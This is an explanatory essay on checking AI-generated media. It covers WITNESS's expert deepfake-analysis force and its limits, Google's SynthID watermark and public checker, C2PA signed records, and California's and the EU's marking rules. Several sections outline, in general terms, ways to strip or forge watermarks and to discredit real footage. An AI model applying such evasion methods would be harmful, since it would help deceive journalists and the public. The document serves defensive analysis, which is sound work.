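In March 2026 journalists at the news agency AFP wanted to check a video of a bomb apparently exploding in the Israeli port of Haifa. Their request went through WITNESS to Recod.ai, a laboratory at the University of Campinas in Brazil, which analysed the video for them, so AFP never handled the detector. Mateus de Padua Vicente, a doctoral student, had to examine the video frame by frame because the laboratory's tool could analyse only still images. The smoke was too smooth, its lighting didn't match the sun, and the picture blurred at the moment of the explosion. Vicente concluded that the video was probably fake, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *IA contra fake news* (2026).

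The magazine also printed Vicente's reasons, which a forger could read. Fact-checkers increasingly ask the Force for detailed explanations because audiences no longer accept a verdict alone. Restricted access keeps the detector from adversaries, but the public won't believe the result unless the findings are published, and adversaries can read those too.

#### What the experts could not settle

Some of the most advanced detectors failed to give reliable results in 36% of the cases from the first two years, according to WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED*. Common reasons were heavy compression and a lack of similar material in the training data. Africa accounted for 30% of the cases, Asia and Europe for 28% each and Latin America for 14%. Almost two thirds were audio recordings. In a third of all cases, the experts turned to other methods, such as examining metadata or tracing the accounts that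 had shared a file.

The Force deliberately takes difficult cases, so the 36% isn't a failure rate for detectors in general. But escalation is meant for difficult cases, and in these even the experts at the top of the chain often couldn't rely on their tools. WITNESS doesn't give the number of cases behind its percentages, so small differences between regions may mean little.

Access to better tools sometimes makes a difference. Mexican journalists tested two versions of a picture of President López Obrador, one showing him with the drug lord El Chapo. Public detectors contradicted each other, and one flagged the original photograph as manipulated. The Force's experts reached a firm conclusion with more advanced tools. *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (anlen, 2025) notes that such expertise is rarely available to journalists.

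Escalation can also move a file away from the people who understand it. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025), a review of the Force's 2025 cases, reports that experts who didn't know the language or local context had to rely on the detectors alone and couldn't spot the detectors' mistakes. The tools also did worse on languages missing from their training data, such as Khmer. When the Force examined a recording said to be of former Bolivian president Evo Morales, a native Spanish-speaking linguist helped confirm that it was authentic.

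In September 2026, WITNESS launched its first regional version of the Force, in Brazil, ahead of the October elections. It pairs Brazilian fact-checkers with Brazilian forensic experts, so a case can reach a specialist without leaving the country (WITNESS's *News and Events*). India has a comparable service, the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which also helps fact-checkers abroad. When a clip of the floods in Nepal and Tibet spread in August 2026, the Philippine organisation VERA Files sent it to the unit, which ran five detectors, examined the clip by eye and judged it to be AI-generated (VERA Files' *Fact check*).

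About a third of the cases submitted to the Force involve real media that someone has called fake, according to WITNESS (2026). In Ghana, a vice-presidential candidate disowned a video of his own campaign speech, although a large crowd had watched the speech and there was footage from several angles. Detectors help less in such cases, because finding no trace of manipulation doesn't prove that there was none. The 2021 paper concentrated on fakes that pass as real, and its scheme has no special route for people who need to prove that something happened.

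Laboratories also have limited capacity. Recod.ai received 20 suspicious videos in 2025, and in the first months of 2026 it analysed about 10 with WITNESS. The Brazilian fact-checking agency Lupa found that false AI-generated content roughly quadrupled between 2024 and 2025, Pesquisa FAPESP reports. A laboratory can examine a handful of videos that might affect an election but can't take every local reporter's requests, so most people who need an answer will still have to use whatever tool they can get.

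### The missing parts

WITNESS used the Force's experience to write the TRIED benchmark, which covers six aspects of a detector: how it performs on real-world files, how well it explains results, who can use it, how fairly it treats different groups, how well its developer maintains it, and how it fits with other ways of checking. The benchmark is a checklist and doesn't produce a score. Its questions include whether people with basic skills can use the tool, whether it works offline, what happens to the files they upload, and whether the developer will withdraw it once updates stop.

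A detector can be open in principle to people who are unable to use it. One fact-checker could not use a voice-recognition tool because it required programming in Python. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025) reports that some free or cheap tools became more expensive after journalists had come to depend on them. It also recommends that developers describe a detector's purpose and limits but not release its source code or the specific patterns it looks for. WITNESS passed on the demand for open tools in 2021, but the advice it published in 2025 favours some secrecy. Both positions are reasonable, but a developer can't fully satisfy both with the same detector.

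In 2026, small, separate services provide vetting, training and detection on demand. None of them offers the graded system from the 2021 paper, in which a vetting organisation gives out accounts for a weaker version of a strong detector and refers serious cases to the full version. A journalist whom Northwestern accepts still has to apply separately to Georgetown, and a case that one group's tools can't resolve reaches another group only if someone at the first knows whom to ask.

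Northwestern decides who gets access by employer, Reality Defender by type of customer, and WITNESS by the difficulty of the case and the experts available. In *IFRC World Disasters Report 2026* (2026), a WITNESS interview about the Red Cross report of the same name, Sam Gregory, then director of WITNESS, warned against leaving proof of what is real to a few people with institutional power. Gregory wanted communities to have detectors and the skill to use them, but admitted that the tools are at best 85 to 90% accurate and do worse on compressed files and less common languages. Many of the people restricted access leaves out have to work with such files.

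## Public checkers for watermarked media, and the laws that require them

Leibowicz and colleagues also advised defenders to "play offense" by getting companies that make generators to mark their output. One such mark is a watermark, a faint signal hidden in the pixels or sound that a checker can find. By the end of 2026, Google had opened its checker to anyone with a suitable account, and California law required free public checkers. Georgetown, by contrast, still had a waiting list for its artifact detectors.

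### A signal put there on purpose

Google DeepMind's watermark is called SynthID. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe the version for images, which uses two neural networks. An encoder takes a finished picture and returns one that looks the same but carries the mark. A decoder takes any picture and decides whether the mark is there. The team trains the two to solve this problem:

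min E[ℓ(g(τ(f(*x*))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(*x*)), −1)], subject to d(*x*, f(*x*)) ≤ ε

Here f is the encoder, g the decoder, *x* a picture and τ a random everyday edit, such as a crop. The penalty ℓ is high when the decoder is wrong, so the first term is large when the decoder misses a mark in an edited picture, and the second when it finds one in a picture that has none. E is the average over many pictures and edits. The condition after the comma keeps the mark invisible by limiting d, which measures how different the marked picture looks, to ε, the most the team will tolerate. A stronger mark would survive more edits but be easier to see.

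Watermarking avoids some of the problems with artifact detectors. The encoder works on finished pictures, so Google can put the same mark on the output of next year's generator, however realistic it is, whereas an artifact detector has to learn each new generator's traces. A student who wants better digital art also has no reason to remove a watermark, because removing it doesn't make the picture look more realistic. However, the checker can recognise only media that somebody chose to mark.

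Gowal and colleagues tested how well watermarks survive ordinary handling by marking 10,000 photographs and editing them in 30 ways that anyone could manage on a phone or computer, including rotation, compression and filters. They set each checker to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures. With each edit at its harshest setting, SynthID-O, the variant that Google supplies to partners, found 99.72% of the watermarks, and the next best system found 83.37%. Watermarks were hardest to detect after combinations of edits, when SynthID-O found 98% and its closest rival found 56%.

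Google took these measurements on its own system, and they cover only accidental changes to the media, not deliberate attacks on the watermark. According to the paper, training a watermark to withstand worst-case attacks is a largely unsolved problem.

### Taking a mark off, or putting one on

An adversary may want to remove the watermark from a fake. A public checker, like a public artifact detector, lets the adversary test altered versions. For example, having another generator redraw a watermarked picture can remove the mark. Gowal and colleagues made SynthID withstand weak, ready-made tools of this kind, but they don't guarantee that it will withstand strong ones.

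A forger can also add a mark to a genuine video, such as one of police violence, so that the checker labels it AI-generated and everyone has a reason to dismiss it. The encoder fits each mark to its picture, so a mark copied to another picture should fail. Google could also store a compact fingerprint of everything its generators produce, and accept a mark only if the picture matches a stored fingerprint. But storage costs money, and chance matches become more common as the collection grows.

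A forger might be able to discredit a real photograph without attacking the watermark. SynthID also marks pictures that AI has edited, so someone could upload the photograph to an AI editor, ask for a trivial change and receive a version with a valid mark. The checker would correctly report that AI had altered the file, but people might conclude that the event never happened. The best response would be to find the original photograph.

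How hard these attacks are depends on who holds the encoder and decoder. Gowal and colleagues consider three settings:

- **Internal service.** Google runs both networks itself, though it may let outsiders submit files to the decoder. Outsiders see marked pictures but not the same pictures without the mark.
- **Service for other companies.** Customers mark their own output, so they hold both versions of a picture. An adversary who gets hold of such pairs can compare them, which makes attacks much easier.
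- **Open models.** Anyone can download the encoder, the decoder or both. Removal becomes so easy that the team worries less about preventing it and more about forgery.

The first setting resembles open queries in the 2021 paper, and the last resembles a public trained model. Google also has a modest aim, which is to make large-scale attacks too expensive for people who can only submit files. The paper mentions a limit on queries as one defence.

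If an adversary worked out how to remove the marks, Google could not fully repair the damage. It can replace the decoder at any time, but it cannot change the marks on pictures already in circulation. Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026). Future checkers will have to recognise the old marks as well as the new ones, so they will still have the old marks' weaknesses.

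### Records that anyone can check

Provenance data can also travel with a file as a signed record. The best-known standard for this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and Gowal and colleagues expect companies to use it alongside watermarks. The signer's software computes a short digest of the file and its record, then signs the digest with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a second, public key, which can't create signatures. The check recomputes the digest and fails if even one pixel has changed since the signing.

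Access to this kind of checker doesn't need to be restricted. People can run it on their own computers as often as they like, because even a million tries don't help a forger find the secret key. The detection dilemma therefore doesn't apply to the forgery of signed records.

Signatures do not stop anyone from removing a provenance record. A screenshot copies the picture without the record, and software often strips records by accident. Most files never had a record, so a missing one is weak evidence of a file's origin. A valid signature shows only who vouches for the record, and a dishonest signer can vouch for a false one.

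A watermark is harder to remove, but its checker reveals more information, which is a good reason to use both. Ideally, anyone could verify a watermark with a public key, but Gowal and colleagues leave that to future work.

### Google opens its checker

Google calls its checker SynthID Detector, although it is not a detector in the sense of the 2021 paper. In 2025 Google gave it to selected journalists, media professionals and researchers for testing. Other people could check files in Google's Gemini app or on OpenAI's website, but each recognised only its own company's marks. In October 2026 Google opened the Detector to users worldwide (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). It recognises SynthID marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao tools, and Google says it will soon recognise those from Apple's.

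Users have to sign in to the site with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that a Google representative, asked whether there was any way around signing in, said these were the only options. Google doesn't vet users by asking who they are or why they want to check a file, but the sign-in lets it count users and suspend them. Activists who avoid these companies for their safety can't use the site.

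Google limits the number of checks per day and forbids bulk checking by software. It deletes uploads after returning the result but keeps a fingerprint of each for 24 hours, Rijo reports. If the fingerprint also matches near-copies, Google could use it to notice somebody testing many versions of one fake.

For an image, the site reports only whether it detected a watermark, with no score that could guide an adversary. For video and audio, it also identifies which segments carry the watermark. This helps a journalist whose clip mixes real and synthetic footage, but it also shows an adversary which segments they still need to alter.

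Google's guidance says the site's checker flags unwatermarked media in very rare cases, but it gives no error rate. Google reports about a million verification requests a day, so even one error in 100,000 could mean up to ten false alarms daily.

#### What "not detected" means

The site states that it is "not a general AI detector". It can find no watermark in a synthetic file because the generator doesn't use SynthID, the file predates the generator's use of SynthID, or heavy editing has damaged the watermark.

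A clean result should be more reassuring when more fakes carry a mark. Suppose a journalist thinks a picture is as likely to be synthetic as real, and the checker never makes a mistake about marks. If half of the synthetic pictures that reach the newsroom are marked, a clean result lowers the chance that this one is synthetic from 50% to 33%. If nine in ten are marked, the chance falls to 9%. If one in ten is marked, it falls only to 47%.

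That newsroom needs to know what share of the synthetic pictures it receives are watermarked. This may be much lower than the share among all synthetic pictures, because someone who wants to fool a newspaper has a reason to avoid watermarks that people making harmless illustrations don't have.

A positive result is much stronger evidence that AI was involved. It still doesn't prove that a picture is deceptive, because the photographer may only have used an AI tool to tidy up the background.

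### California's free checkers

California passed the first version of its law, SB 942, as the *California AI Transparency Act* (California Business and Professions Code, 2024). It required companies whose generators had more than a million monthly users to put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio they generated, and to provide a free public tool for checking whether their own generator had made or altered a file. A second law, AB 853, postponed the start from January to 2 August 2026. On 30 September 2026, SB 1000 rewrote the rules with immediate effect.

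The older law called the required product an "AI detection tool", which suggested it could recognise any synthetic file. SB 1000 calls it a "disclosure verification tool", which is more accurate because a company has never had to recognise anyone else's output. SB 1000 keeps the central duty but changes several rules on access and privacy (text in CalMatters, 2026).

| | SB 942 | SB 1000 |
|---|---|---|
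| Who must provide a checker | Companies whose generators have over a million monthly users | Any company whose generator is open to the public in California |
| Access | Free and public | Free and public |
| Permitted reasons for limits | Demonstrable risks to the security or integrity of the generator | The same, and malicious misuse of the checker |
| Users' personal information | No collection, except contact details from people who agree | Nothing beyond what is "strictly necessary" to comply, with a similar exception |
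| Submitted files | Deletion once no longer needed | No separate deadline, but the limit on personal information covers the files' contents |
| Another company's checker | No provision | Allowed if it meets the law's rules, can read the marks and is easy to find |

SB 942 made it hard to keep adversaries out, partly because it restricted the collection of personal information, which in California can include even an internet address. Companies need to know who people are to vet them, and need to link queries to a person or account to notice a suspicious series. The law also let companies limit access because of risks to the generator but didn't mention risks to the checker, so it was unclear whether they could block someone practising how to remove a watermark.

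SB 1000 fixes the second problem by letting companies limit access to prevent malicious misuse of the checker. It only partly fixes the first. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the new privacy rule as broader, since it also covers the use, sale and sharing of personal information. But the rule replaces a nearly flat ban on collection with a test of what is strictly necessary to comply with the law. A company could argue that it needs account records to stop misuse. A critic could reply that the law allows companies to stop misuse but doesn't require it, so the records are not necessary for compliance.

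SB 1000 forbids companies from requiring personal information beyond the same strict minimum for access to a checker. Google's site has a login, and opening an account with Google, Apple or OpenAI usually means giving the company some personal information. If Google relies on the site to meet its duty in California, it may have to show that the login is necessary. It would also need to justify its ban on bulk checking, because the law requires companies to let users call the checker from other software. A daily cap looks easier to defend because the law allows reasonable limits, and a cap applies equally to everyone without making them identify themselves.

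Small companies can now direct their users to someone else's checker, which should spare people from trying a dozen sites. This could also leave a few large companies running the checkers that everyone depends on.

#### Marks that get lost

A checker is useful only if the mark is still in the file. From January 2027, AB 853 requires large platforms to look for standard provenance data in the files they distribute, show users what they find, and avoid knowingly stripping that data where technically feasible. The law addresses platforms that discard signed records, but an adversary can still strip a record before uploading the file.

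California's lawmakers knew the technology was immature. SB 1000's author, Senator Josh Becker, says some marking methods can't yet withstand forgery or even file compression, according to *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier draft of the bill. SB 1000 requires marks that are "extraordinarily difficult to remove", but only to the extent technically feasible.

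Becker also worried that visible labels lead people to assume that anything unlabeled is authentic. SB 1000 dropped the earlier duty to offer users such labels. But a public checker can create the same false impression if people read "not detected" as "real".

### Europe's voluntary code

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generators to mark synthetic output so that software can recognise it. Maxwell (2026) reports in *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* that the first phase of the European rules took effect the same August weekend as California's, and that Becker had worked with EU lawmakers on the legislation.

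A voluntary code from June 2026 sets out how companies can meet the European duty. Under the code, checkers should in principle be free, with an exception for small providers. California has removed its threshold of a million users, extending its requirement to smaller companies, but it lets them use someone else's checker.

The code also covers forensic detection, which means recognising synthetic media that carry no mark, but leaves it optional because the technology is not considered mature enough. The concern in the 2021 paper was evasion, but the practical result is similar. Neither the code nor California's law requires a company to open an artifact detector to the public, so its developer can still decide who gets to use it.

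### Media that nobody marked

Public watermark checkers remove part of the detection dilemma. The 2021 paper's case for secrecy rested mainly on unskilled adversaries, who are also the people most likely to use a popular generator and leave its watermark in place. A teacher or a local reporter can now catch some of their fakes without a vetting organisation or a forensic expert.

But the same people can switch to another app. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, websites for making fake nudes received over 200 million visits in the first half of 2024, and open-source generators had made such abuse cheaper and easier. Their operators have little reason to add a mark. A mark would also do little to help the victim, because a fake nude can humiliate someone even when everybody knows it is fake.

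Starting in January 2027, AB 853 bars sites that host generators for download from knowingly offering any that fail to add the required marks. Someone who downloads a compliant generator may still be able to delete the marking step from its code, and SB 1000 does not require the original company to monitor what licensees do with it. Copies people downloaded earlier will keep working, and a state intelligence service can build its own generator.

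Journalists still need artifact detectors for unmarked media, so the conflict over who should have access to them remains. It may involve fewer files, since a newsroom can run the free watermark check first and send experts, whose time is scarce, only the files in which it finds no mark. Those files will be harder to assess on average, because they will include the work of people who took care to avoid a mark. And if a researcher publishes a good method for removing watermarks, a hobbyist can build it into a free video editor, as in the 2021 paper's scenario for artifacts.
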